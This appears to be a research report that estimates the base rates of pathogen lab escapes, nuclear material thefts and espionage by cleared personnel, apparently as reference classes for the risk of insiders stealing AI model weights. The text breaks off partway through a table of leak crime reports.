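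For the rest of the world, researchers have had to collect cases from publications and the news. David Manheim and Gregory Lewis collected 71 incidents this way for *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022). In each, human decisions or mistakes led to exposure to, or infection with, a highly infectious pathogen. The list includes deliberate events as well as accidents, but leaves out infections from treating patients in natural outbreaks.

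Manheim and Lewis's dataset lists 71 incidents in 42 years, or about 1.7 a year worldwide, whereas the American register received 196 release reports in 2016 alone. Much of the gap exists because the register covers minor events, such as torn gloves, that would rarely qualify for the dataset. The rest exists because few incidents become public. The dataset is useful for identifying what kinds of things go wrong, but it can't provide an incident rate because it doesn't include the number of laboratories or workers.

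*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (*The Lancet Microbe*, 2024), reviews journal articles and media reports. It lists 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and separately counts 16 escapes. Anthrax bacteria, the SARS virus and poliovirus accounted for three escapes each, *Brucella* bacteria and foot-and-mouth disease virus for two each, and smallpox virus, H5N1 influenza and the bacterium that causes melioidosis for one each.

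Half of the 309 infections were with a single type of *Salmonella*, which laboratories normally handle at BSL-2, so the total is weak evidence about high containment. The 16 escapes are more relevant, at about 0.7 a year worldwide. Blacksell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on public reports biases their results. A country with a free press and compulsory reporting will contribute more cases than one that keeps its accidents secret, even if its true accident rate is no higher.

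The American register and a worldwide search can seem to disagree even when both are accurate. For example, the select agent programme reports that no laboratory worker has died since 2003 from work with select agents in regulated laboratories, but in 2009 a University of Chicago scientist died after catching plague from a weakened strain in his laboratory. The regulations excluded that strain because it was supposed to be harmless.

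### Escapes that reached the public

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) gives strong evidence that spores escaped into the air from a military microbiology facility. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, which matched the wind direction on 2 April, and livestock had died further along the same line. The immediate cause is less certain. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote, based on what others had told him, that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and the next shift had started production without replacing it.

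The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in three places after the 2003 epidemic had ended. In Singapore that September, a student fell ill after working with West Nile virus samples contaminated with the SARS virus. In Taiwan in December, a military scientist caught the virus after cleaning up spilled waste in a high-containment laboratory. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing in the spring of 2004, two researchers at a national virology institute fell ill, and the outbreak grew to nine people, including one researcher's mother, who died. Chinese investigators traced the infections to virus that staff had treated to make it harmless and then used outside high containment without checking that the treatment had worked.

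Of the three, only the Beijing case was an escape in the sense used here. All three infections would count as releases, so the number of infected workers can't be used to measure the number of outbreaks.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in Surrey, England, and eventually infected animals on eight farms. The strain no longer circulated in animals, but a government research institute and a vaccine manufacturer were both working with it on the site. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably entered old, leaking drains, contaminated the soil during heavy rain, and left the site on the wheels of construction vehicles. The laboratories were licensed to handle the highest category of animal pathogen, but the pipes between them and the final treatment plant were a weak point. The organisations on the site had disagreed about paying to maintain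 those pipes.

The largest of these escapes by number of infections began in Lanzhou, China, in the summer of 2019. A factory making brucellosis vaccine for animals used expired disinfectant, so its waste gas still contained live bacteria. The wind carried them to a neighbouring veterinary institute and beyond, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive. Because the source was a factory, a rate for research laboratories should include this case only if the denominator also includes vaccine factories.

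All of these breaches were accidental. At Sverdlovsk, Pirbright and Lanzhou, the microbe escaped through poorly maintained air or waste systems. In Beijing, infected staff carried it out. These cases are weak evidence about theft, because nobody was trying to obtain the microbe and most of what escaped was useless to anyone. They are better evidence about how carelessness persists in places with strict rules.

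In a smaller American case in 2008, routine testing found brucellosis in a cow from a disease-free herd next to a research herd. USDA and HHS suspended the facility's research, and USDA imposed a $425,000 penalty. The table lists this case only as a release with a confirmed infection, without showing that the microbe had spread from the experiment to neighbouring animals.

### The anthrax letters

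The most important alleged insider case predates the register. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In 2002, Congress passed the laws on which the present reporting system is based.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at USAMRIID, had prepared and posted the letters alone. Investigators had found four unusual genetic variants in the spores and matched them to a flask that Ivins was responsible for. They also relied on circumstantial evidence, including the late hours he had spent alone in his laboratory shortly before the letters went out. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

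At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academies reviewed the science and reported in 2011. It agreed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which is common in laboratories, and that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being their source. But it concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from, because the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. It found that the FBI hadn't explored that possibility thoroughly enough. The committee did not assess the rest of the case against Ivins.

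For a base rate, who the culprit was matters less than whether he had authorised access. Only a limited number of laboratories held the Ames strain, and making such concentrated spores took skill and equipment. It is therefore more likely that an insider at some laboratory was responsible than that Ivins in particular was, although theft by an outsider remains possible. It seems reasonable to code the case as an insider breach and note that it is alleged. An analyst who is 80% confident that an insider was responsible could count it as 0.8 of an event.

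It is harder to decide whether to count the alleged theft at all. The letters prompted the register, so Sevilla and Erdil would advise leaving them out of any record that starts in 2001. The table shows no thefts in 20 years, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.5/20, or 2.5% a year, for the whole American programme. A fairer way to include the letters is to start the record in 1997, when the United States began to regulate transfers of select agents for unrelated reasons. Adding the six years before 2003 makes one alleged theft in 26 programme-years, or about 4% a year.

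Both rates are per programme-year, so neither is the risk for a single laboratory. The 2.5% and 4% figures are close partly by luck, since the first is calculated from an assumed half of an event and the second from one real but disputed event.

### Counts by cause

Releases at registered entities happen in many ways. The next table adds up the reports for 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2020. The 2016 figures include only events that may have exposed a worker.

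| What went wrong | Number |
|---|---|
| Protective equipment failed | 72 |
| Staff worked outside a safety cabinet | 63 |
| Laboratory equipment failed | 51 |
| Material spilled | 44 |
| A needle or other sharp object broke the skin | 42 |
| Staff departed from procedure | 16 |
| An infected animal bit or scratched someone | 13 |
| An animal escaped inside the facility | 5 |
| Decontamination or inactivation failed | 3 |

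The 303 reports list 309 mechanisms because six reports in 2020 listed two each. Every category describes an accident, partly because the form covers what happened physically and has no box for a deliberate release. However, none of the reports describes a deliberate release.

Sorting the whole record by the rule for mixed cases gives a lopsided count:

| Evidence | Accidental | Insider | External |
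|---|---|---|---|
| Releases at registered American entities in the four years above | 303 | 0 | 0 |
| Escapes at Sverdlovsk, Beijing, Pirbright and Lanzhou | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed thefts in about 20 years of the American register | – | 0 | 0 |
| American cases outside the register's count | – | 1 alleged (2001) | 1 suspected (2017) |

The rows can't be added together, because each has a different denominator and the escapes are a selection of well-known cases. Only the two events in the bottom row resemble the theft of model weights, and neither led to a conviction or a settled account of what happened. Anyone estimating a theft rate from laboratory data has to use either a long record that contains no thefts or these two uncertain events, which that record excludes.

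## Nuclear material: accounting gaps, thefts and break-ins

Unlike the laboratory record, the record for nuclear sites includes confirmed thefts. Nuclear sites also weigh and analyse their stock, so a theft should show up as a shortfall even if nobody saw the thief. At large plants, however, the measurements are too imprecise to reveal a small theft.

The materials that matter most are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, because someone could use them in a bomb. HEU contains at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235, compared with less than 1% in natural uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants chemically separate it from the used fuel. IPFM, an international panel of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of unused HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of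 2025.

### How a plant looks for missing material

A plant draws up a material balance for a fixed period, often a year. Staff take the opening stock, add everything that arrived and subtract everything that left, which gives the amount that should be there. Then they measure what is there. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

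Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. Staff measure 580 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg.

Staff at a store of sealed containers can count the items, so the MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, according to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*. Operators of plants that process powders and liquids expect a nonzero MUF, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment. The MUF can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

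Whether 20 kg is alarming depends on the size of the errors. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the manual for a program that simulates material balances, derives the standard deviation of the MUF, written σ. In simplified form:

σ² = the sum, over everything measured, of (quantity × relative error)²

The full version separates random errors from systematic ones, which a badly calibrated instrument repeats every time. If the plant measures its receipts and shipments to within 0.2% and its stocks to within 0.5%, the four errors are 16 kg, 15.8 kg, 2.5 kg and 2.9 kg. Squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root gives a σ of 23 kg. The 20 kg gap is unremarkable because it is smaller than σ.

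### The smallest theft a plant can notice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much unused material within a month.

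The plant in the example can't come close. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever the MUF exceeds 1.645σ, or 38 kg, which keeps false alarms to 5% of balances. A theft must exceed that threshold by another 1.645σ to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The smallest theft the plant can reliably detect is therefore 3.29σ, or 75 kg, which is more than nine significant quantities.

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan was described by Carnegie Endowment (2004) as able to recover up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites an estimate by the physicist Marvin Miller that, with a 1% measurement error and one material balance a year, a theft there would have to exceed 246 kg to be detected. That is more than 30 times the 8 kg that counts as one significant quantity. Detecting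 a theft of 8 kg at a plant handling 8 tonnes a year would require a combined measurement error of about 0.03%.

If someone steals 8 kg from the plant in the example, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to 10%. An analyst who put the chance of such a theft at 1% should raise that estimate to about 1.9% after an alarm and lower it to 0.95% after a year without one. A large MUF is therefore weak evidence of theft, and a small MUF is even weaker evidence that nothing was stolen.

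The Sandia manual reports work by the statisticians Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showing that more frequent balances don't help catch a thief who takes a little at a time. For the same rate of false alarms, a single balance over the whole period is at least as likely to detect a slow loss as a series of shorter ones. Shorter balances do help show when and where material disappeared. Plants also rely on guards, cameras and seals, so a theft too small to show up in the accounts may still be hard to carry out.

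### Gaps with innocent explanations, and a loss that nobody noticed

A plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, had built up a MUF of about 69 kg by 1994. The operator blamed powder stuck inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. It could measure that powder only to within about 15%, so more than a significant quantity could have been missing. Lyman recounts that the operator resisted opening the boxes until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, found most of the plutonium in the plant, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

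The American gap is larger and will probably never close. In 1996 the Department of Energy listed 2.8 tonnes of plutonium as unaccounted for, and a later report listed 3.2 tonnes of HEU. By 2012 the plutonium figure had fallen to 2.4 tonnes because workers closing old facilities had found some of it. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, writes in *Beyond Crises* that the gap is very likely due to waste and overestimates of production rather than theft, but that the accounting was too poor to be sure.

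The Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, England, had the opposite failure. A pipe began leaking in 2004, and about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities, ran out of the process. According to Lyman, nobody noticed the loss for eight months. The accounting staff found a discrepancy before the safety instruments, several of which weren't working, revealed the leak. The plutonium stayed inside the plant and none was stolen, but the loss was far larger than any known theft.

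### The disputed case at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed highly enriched uranium (HEU) at Apollo, Pennsylvania. In the mid-1960s, its poor records suggested that hundreds of kilograms were missing. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, had no rules on how private companies should protect such material and assumed they would look after it because it was valuable.

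One theory is that the company's senior managers stole the uranium and gave it to Israel for its weapons programme. Bunn thinks the balance of evidence favours this, though he doubts anyone will ever know for certain. Most of the evidence for it concerns the people involved. NUMEC's founder, Zalman Shapiro, had close business ties with Israel, and in 1968 the plant's Israeli visitors included Rafi Eitan, an intelligence officer whose visit request described him as a chemist.

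The other explanation is that the uranium went into waste, filters, floors and equipment, and that bad bookkeeping made the loss look suspicious. The Commission's investigation found no evidence of theft. Shapiro denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him. A fuel plant in Tennessee also reported a large amount of material unaccounted for in 1965 and continued to exceed its statistical limits for decades, which suggests that plants of that period could lose track of a great deal of uranium even when none was diverted to another country.

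The MUF would be large under either reading, so it can't settle the dispute. If the theft happened, it was an insider breach by the people in charge of the site, with an external second cause. Someone who finds Bunn's judgement persuasive but not conclusive might count it as 0.6 of an event.

### What the IAEA database contains

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database is the closest thing to a global register of nuclear thefts. On 23 March 2026 the agency published totals for 1993 to 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports 4,626 incidents, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of the thefts, and nearly 70% of those in the past decade, happened during authorised transport.

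The database covers far more than theft. IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* invites states to report lost and found material, illegal disposal, and scams in which someone offers harmless material as nuclear. The agency divides the incidents into three groups by intent:

- 359 had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking, malicious use or fraud.
- 1,120 came with too little information to tell.
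- 3,147 probably had no such connection.

Even the 359 incidents include some frauds. BusinessLive's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) reported that almost 86% of the incidents then in that group were trafficking, fewer than 2% were malicious use, and the rest were scams and frauds.

Most of the stolen or missing items are radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which can't be used to make a nuclear bomb. A thief may take a gauge from a building site because it looks valuable as scrap. Only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), and that category includes natural and low-enriched uranium. Investigators confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4% of the reported thefts, or about 29.

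Some press accounts made the unrecovered material sound worse than it is. The IAEA's announcement stated that the material was still missing in more than 59% of the transport thefts, and put "about 400 incidents" next to that percentage. The 400 must be the total number of transport thefts, since 55% of 730 is about 400. Material is therefore still missing from about 240 thefts, most of which probably involved industrial or medical sources. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026) gave 400 as the number of unrecovered thefts, and Environment Africa Magazine (2026) reported over 400 unresolved incidents of stolen "nuclear materials".

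Reporting to this database is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The yearly total rose from 147 to 236, which the IAEA attributes to states reporting older incidents late. A change in one state's reporting practice also raised the figures for 2006 and 2007. Trends in the database may therefore reflect changes in reporting as much as changes in crime.

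### The much smaller count of weapon-usable material

A table in IAEA (2019) gives a breakdown for HEU and plutonium up to the end of 2018. It leaves out smoke detectors and neutron sources, which contain plutonium in forms of little use for a bomb.

| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | All incidents | HEU | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 285 | 12 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 965 | 3 | 1 |
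| None, or unlikely | 2,247 | 18 | 1 |
| Total | 3,497 | 33 | 4 |

About 1% of the incidents involved weapon-usable material, and more than half of those had no apparent link to trafficking. Some were shipments of scrap metal contaminated with enriched uranium.

Other researchers have counted such cases differently. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* (2001) lists 13 confirmed thefts or diversions from former Soviet sites, excluding cases that involved minuscule amounts. Zaitseva and Steinhausler found 25 highly credible trafficking cases worldwide since 1991, compared with more than 800 involving other radioactive material. Bunn starts with 18 incidents that governments confirmed to the IAEA for 1993 to 2007. He excludes three accidental losses, adds three well-documented Russian thefts missing from the IAEA's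 database, and arrives at roughly 20 cases of theft and smuggling.

The 15 deliberate cases on Bunn's list and the three Russian thefts add up to only about 16 kg, nearly all of it HEU. That is less than one significant quantity. Some smugglers claimed to be carrying samples from a larger stock. In 2011, for example, Moldovan police arrested six people who had 4.4 grams of HEU and had offered to sell 9 kg.

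### Who took it, and how they were caught

The best-documented theft took place in 1992 at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Top Ten Cases of Nuclear Thefts Gone Wrong*, Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer there, stole about 1.5 kg of HEU over five months. He took a little at a time so that each theft passed as ordinary processing loss. Material balances are worst at detecting slow losses like this. Police caught him at the Podolsk railway station during an unrelated investigation.

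Sailors and officers were behind the two naval thefts of 1993 in northern Russia. In July, thieves took fuel containing 1.8 kg of HEU from a base at Andreyeva Guba. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports that one of those arrested was a guard, and that a court convicted two enlisted men, who had implicated two officers. In November, a group that included two naval officers stole 4.5 kg from the Sevmorput shipyard near Murmansk. The authorities recovered it seven months later, after one suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer.

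*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) examined ten cases of theft from former Soviet sites between 1992 and 1995 and concluded that in most, an employee had acted alone, driven by poverty. The thieves were usually amateurs who had no buyer when they stole the material, and many of the eventual buyers were undercover officers.

Their full table, which runs to 2001, has 17 cases in which material left its site or turned up for sale. The table describes someone finding material missing from a site in only two cases, at Andreyeva Guba and at an abandoned institute in Sukhumi, Georgia. Most of the others came to light through police stings, tips, border checks or luck. These methods catch people who are bad at selling, so we may learn little from the known cases about thieves who had a buyer from the start.

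Several seizures can also come from one theft. Police recovered 2.7 kg of HEU in Prague in December 1994 and two smaller amounts in the Czech Republic the following June, apparently from the same source. An earlier sample from Landshut, Germany, had the same enrichment, 87.7%. Two seizures in Munich in 1994 were also linked. If these links are right, the 15 deliberate incidents on the IAEA's list represent about 11 episodes.

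The pace was far from constant. Ten cases in three and a half years is a rate of nearly three a year. Potter and Sokova then found no confirmed case from mid-1995 until 1998, except possibly the loss at Sukhumi, which nobody can date. At the earlier rate, three quiet years in a row would have had a probability of about 1 in 5,000. Something had therefore changed, but it could have been security, which foreign aid was improving, or the skill of the smugglers. The quantities do suggest an improvement. According to Physics Today, the last seizure of weapon-usable material in kilograms dates from 1994. (Russian agents seized another 1.7 kg in June 1995, but it had left its plant in May 1994.)

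Official statements and news reports add to the uncertainty. In 1999 one senior Russian official spoke of 52 thefts of nuclear material, while another spoke a year later of at least 23 attempts in a decade. Some Russian analysts suspect that their government invented or altered a 3 kg case in St Petersburg that appears on most lists. Newspapers have announced "weapons-grade" seizures that turned out to be low-enriched uranium, and Potter and Sokova found that corrections rarely received any coverage.

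### Break-ins, sabotage and misplaced warheads

In November 2007 two armed groups attacked Pelindaba, a South African site that stored hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One group got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled the intrusion detectors, entered the emergency control centre and shot a worker. The attackers left without the site's security force engaging them. They took no uranium, and nobody has established what they wanted. The case counts as external, although the attackers' ability to disable the detectors suggests they may have had inside help.

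In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Several safeguards failed at once, and the activists reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores much of its HEU. They painted slogans on it and waited for the guards. This was also an external breach. They didn't try to enter the building, so the incident is little evidence of whether they could have.

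Someone sabotaged the Doel-4 power reactor in Belgium in August 2014 by draining the oil that lubricated its turbine. The turbine overheated, the reactor shut down automatically, and the plant stayed out of service until December. Investigators suspected an insider, because the culprit had to know which valve to open and be able to reach it, but no court has convicted anyone. A clearer example of insider sabotage occurred in 1982 at the Koeberg power station in South Africa, where an employee who opposed apartheid set off explosives before the operators had loaded any fuel. Both cases show what an insider can do, but they don't count as thefts because no nuclear material was taken.

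The American warheads were misplaced by accident. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads instead of dummies. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised. The warheads stayed in the Air Force's hands throughout, but nobody was guarding them as nuclear weapons. On the severity scale, this was a loss from inventory.

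No one is known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon, but this is limited evidence of good security, because even poor defences go unbreached when nobody attacks them. Bunn quotes a veteran of American nuclear security who believed that, before 1973, the United States had kept all its weapons only because nobody had tried to take one. In 1960 a congressional team visiting a base in Europe found armed aircraft with foreign pilots, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry. Mock attacks, which the industry calls force-on-force exercises, provide evidence about defences without a real raid.

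### Which rates can be calculated

The database has no count of the sites or people at risk. Dividing its incidents by 145 states wouldn't give a useful rate, because most states report nothing in a typical year and a state that reports nothing may still have had thefts. A rate per site-year for weapon-usable material would require a list of every site that held it each year, and no public list exists. A rate per person would require the number of people with access. Without these figures, the roughly 20 known cases can't show how likely a particular site or employee is to be involved in a theft.

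For shipments, it is possible to estimate a theft rate. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate of 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material a year. About 400 transport thefts in 33 years is 12 a year, or roughly one reported theft per 1.6 million shipments. But both the shipments and the stolen material are mostly medical and industrial, so this rate has almost no bearing on how often thieves rob guarded plutonium convoys.

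The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which would be enough to estimate a rate of sabotage if anyone had a complete list of cases. Koeberg and Doel-4 are only two well-known cases, so dividing two by 20,000 would give a misleadingly low rate.

The United States has run a nuclear weapons programme for about 80 years without a confirmed theft of enough material for a bomb. The Jeffreys estimate of the theft rate is 0.5/80, or 0.6% per programme-year. Counting Apollo as a theft raises it to 1.5/80, or 1.9%. Both figures assume that no other such theft accounts for part of the tonnes of material still missing from the records.

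The former Soviet states had 13 confirmed cases in 11 years, none involving a significant quantity. Their count is therefore zero under the definition used for the American rate, though it looks far worse, at more than one a year, when smaller thefts are included. The choice of threshold depends on whether the analyst wants to measure security, since even a theft of grams proves that someone got past the guards, or danger, since a theft of kilograms matters more for building a bomb.

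### Counts by cause

| Evidence | Accidental | Insider | External | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 HEU and plutonium incidents confirmed to the IAEA, 1993–2007 | 3 | At least 2 | 0 known | Up to 13 |
| Luch and the two naval thefts | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Break-ins at Pelindaba and Y-12 (nothing taken) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sabotage at Koeberg and Doel-4 (nothing taken) | 0 | 1, and 1 apparent | 0 | 0 |
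| Warheads at Minot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apollo | – | 1 alleged | – | – |

The two insiders in the top row are an employee of the Elektrostal fuel plant near Moscow and a worker who took traces of plutonium from a disused plant at Karlsruhe, Germany. In most of the other cases, police caught a smuggler or middleman and published nothing about who had removed the material. Potter and Sokova found that lone employees committed most of the early thefts. If they are right, several of the 13 unknown cases belong in the insider column.

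In every case where the thief's position is known, the thief had authorised access or worked with someone who did. The two external break-ins showed that outsiders could reach sensitive areas, but neither ended in a theft. As with the laboratory table, adding up the rows would be misleading. The 13 unknown cases outnumber the confirmed insider thefts in the table.

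## Classified information: how often cleared people and systems fail

The nuclear cases don't give a rate per person, because nobody has published how many people had access. For classified information, the United States publishes how many people are cleared to see it, and Pentagon researchers have counted those known to have betrayed it. Dividing the second number by the first gives the rate at which cleared people are caught.

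A security clearance is an official decision that someone may see secrets up to a certain level. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some Top Secret material is kept in special compartments, and people need separate approval to see it.

### Who is in the count

The usual source on American spies is a database kept by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon office founded in 1986 after the Navy discovered that its radioman John Walker had been spying for the Soviet Union for nearly 20 years. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used the database to study 209 people who committed espionage or closely related crimes in that period.

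Most of the 209 had been convicted. The database also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, if the evidence against them was clear, and people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Attempts count even if no foreign state learned anything, as when a sailor offers secrets to an undercover FBI agent. Coders worked mainly from press accounts, books and other open sources. The database omits spies who have not been caught or whose cases remain secret.

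| Began spying | People | Held a clearance at the start | Volunteered | Caught before passing anything | Active for five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 34 | 6 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 47 | 29 | 19 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 39 | 19 | 12 |

Herbig sorts people by the year they began spying, so the count in the last row will grow as more cases come to light. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and she later worked as a lawyer for several American government agencies. The FBI made the charges against her public only in 2013.

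Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 29 had no clearance, so a rate per clearance holder has to exclude them. Some of them were accomplices, such as Rosario Ames, whose husband Aldrich was a CIA officer spying for Moscow. Including both spouses would also count one breach twice.

### Volunteers, recruits and motives

Since 1990, 39 of the spies have volunteered and 27 have been recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27, and friends or relatives recruited the other 11. A developer that watches only for approaches by foreign agents would therefore miss most insiders like these.

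Money was the main motive for 47 of the 74 people who began spying in the 1980s, many of them young servicemen whom the FBI caught quickly. Of the 67 who began later, 25 spied mainly for money and 24 mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause. Among the 50 people in the latest group whose payment is known, 34 received nothing.

PERSEREC's next study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), used a different sample, made up of 83 people who had deliberately removed Defense Department material without permission. All were arrested after 19 November 1985 and had been convicted or had pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Seven had never tried to pass the material to anyone. PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, a list that runs to September 2024, includes no later study of this kind.

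Money was again the most common motive, but few of the 83 had shown signs of financial trouble, so Jaros and colleagues attributed it to greed rather than debt. Only nine had apparently chosen their job in order to steal. The rest seem to have decided to steal after they were hired, which limits what a background check can detect. In 32 cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone had reported it.

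Of the 79 people whose dates are known, 32 were arrested within two years, while 11 carried on for more than ten. In the 23 cases where both the person's clearance and the classification of what they took are known, nobody took anything above their own level. This suggests that people steal what their job lets them reach, which supports using the number of people with access as the measure of exposure.

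### The rate per person

The official count of clearance holders for October 2012, only the third ever made, was 4,917,751, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. The total reached 5.1 million a year later. The Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) reported that it fell to 4.5 million in 2014 as agencies removed people who no longer needed access. By late 2016 it was just over 4 million (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

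As of October 2019, 4,243,937 people had passed the vetting for an American security clearance, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Of these, 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning that they had been briefed and could see secrets at that time.

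Nobody has an official series going back to 1990, so the denominator needs an assumption. If an average of 4 million people held clearances over the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, the exposure was 104 million person-years. The 37 cleared people in Herbig's latest group then give

37 / 104,000,000 = 0.036 per 100,000 person-years

or about one known offender for every 2.8 million years of holding a clearance.

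The count of 37 and the number of clearance holders could both be wrong. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, its 95% interval is 26 to 51. The average number of clearance holders might have been anywhere from 3 to 5 million. Combining the extremes gives a range of 0.02 to 0.065 per 100,000. Counting only people in access would raise the central figure by about 40%, if the 2019 proportion held throughout. Excluding people caught before they passed anything would lower it by about a quarter.

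The study by Jaros and colleagues allows a rough check. At least 53 of its 83 offenders held a clearance when they started. Dividing those 53 by 4 million people over 32 years gives 0.041 per 100,000 people per year. The real figure for the Defense Department must be higher, because some of those 4 million worked elsewhere. Many of the same spies are in both studies, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

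The rate is higher for people with higher clearances. Of Herbig's 37, 26 held Top Secret clearances. About 1.4 million people held that clearance in both 2014 and 2019, and applying that figure to the whole period gives a rate of 0.071 per 100,000 a year. The rate for Secret clearances is about 0.016. People with Top Secret access have more to sell, and foreign services have more reason to approach them. They may also be more likely to get caught, because agencies watch them more closely. For an engineer who can access a frontier model's weights, the Top Secret rate seems the better starting point.

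The rate has also fallen since the 1980s. Fifty cleared people began spying in that decade, or five a year, compared with 1.4 a year afterwards. A drop in the number of clearance holders is unlikely to explain this, because there would have to have been more than three times as many in the 1980s. The end of the Cold War removed the main buyer, the Soviet Union, and many of the amateurs who had hoped to sell to it.

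The current pace may be higher again. The security company Bastille (2025) lists two people charged in March 2025 over photographs of classified documents: Jian Zhao, an Army sergeant, and Michael Schena, a State Department desk officer. In May the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who allegedly copied secrets by hand for a foreign government. Three cases in five months is above the average rate since 1990, but the comparison is rough because Herbig counted people by when they began spying, not by when prosecutors charged them.

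### Disclosures to the press and the public

Seven of Herbig's cases are leaks, in which someone gave secrets to a journalist, campaigner, lobbyist or website rather than to a foreign state. One of the seven, the former CIA officer John Kiriakou, no longer had a clearance. Removing the other six from the 37 leaves 31 spies, or 0.030 per 100,000 person-years. The rate for the six convicted leakers is 0.006.

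Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, is the best known of the seven. In 2010 she sent the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of diplomatic cables and military reports. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, copied many of its files and gave them to journalists in 2013. Herbig discusses him but leaves him out of the 209 because he fled to Russia before any trial.

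In 2017 Reality Winner, another NSA contractor, printed a single report on Russian interference in the 2016 election and mailed it to a news site. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared hundreds of pages of classified documents with an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends. An Air Force investigation found that some of his superiors had known he was looking at intelligence he didn't need and hadn't fully reported it. In June 2025, a judge sentenced the CIA analyst Asif Rahman to 37 months in prison for leaking documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran.

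Only Manning and Snowden copied anywhere near as much secret material as stealing model weights would require. The other cases show that people disclose secrets for reasons no employer would think to look for.

Prosecutions are a poor measure of how often leaks happen. A better one is the number of "crimes reports", in which an agency tells the Justice Department that someone may have illegally disclosed classified information:

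| Year | Reports | Year | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 44 | 2015 | 18 |
| 2010 | 33 | 2016 | 37 |
| 2011 | 41 | 2017 | 120 |
| 2012 | 46 | 2018 | 88 |
| 2013 | 55 | 2019 | 71 |
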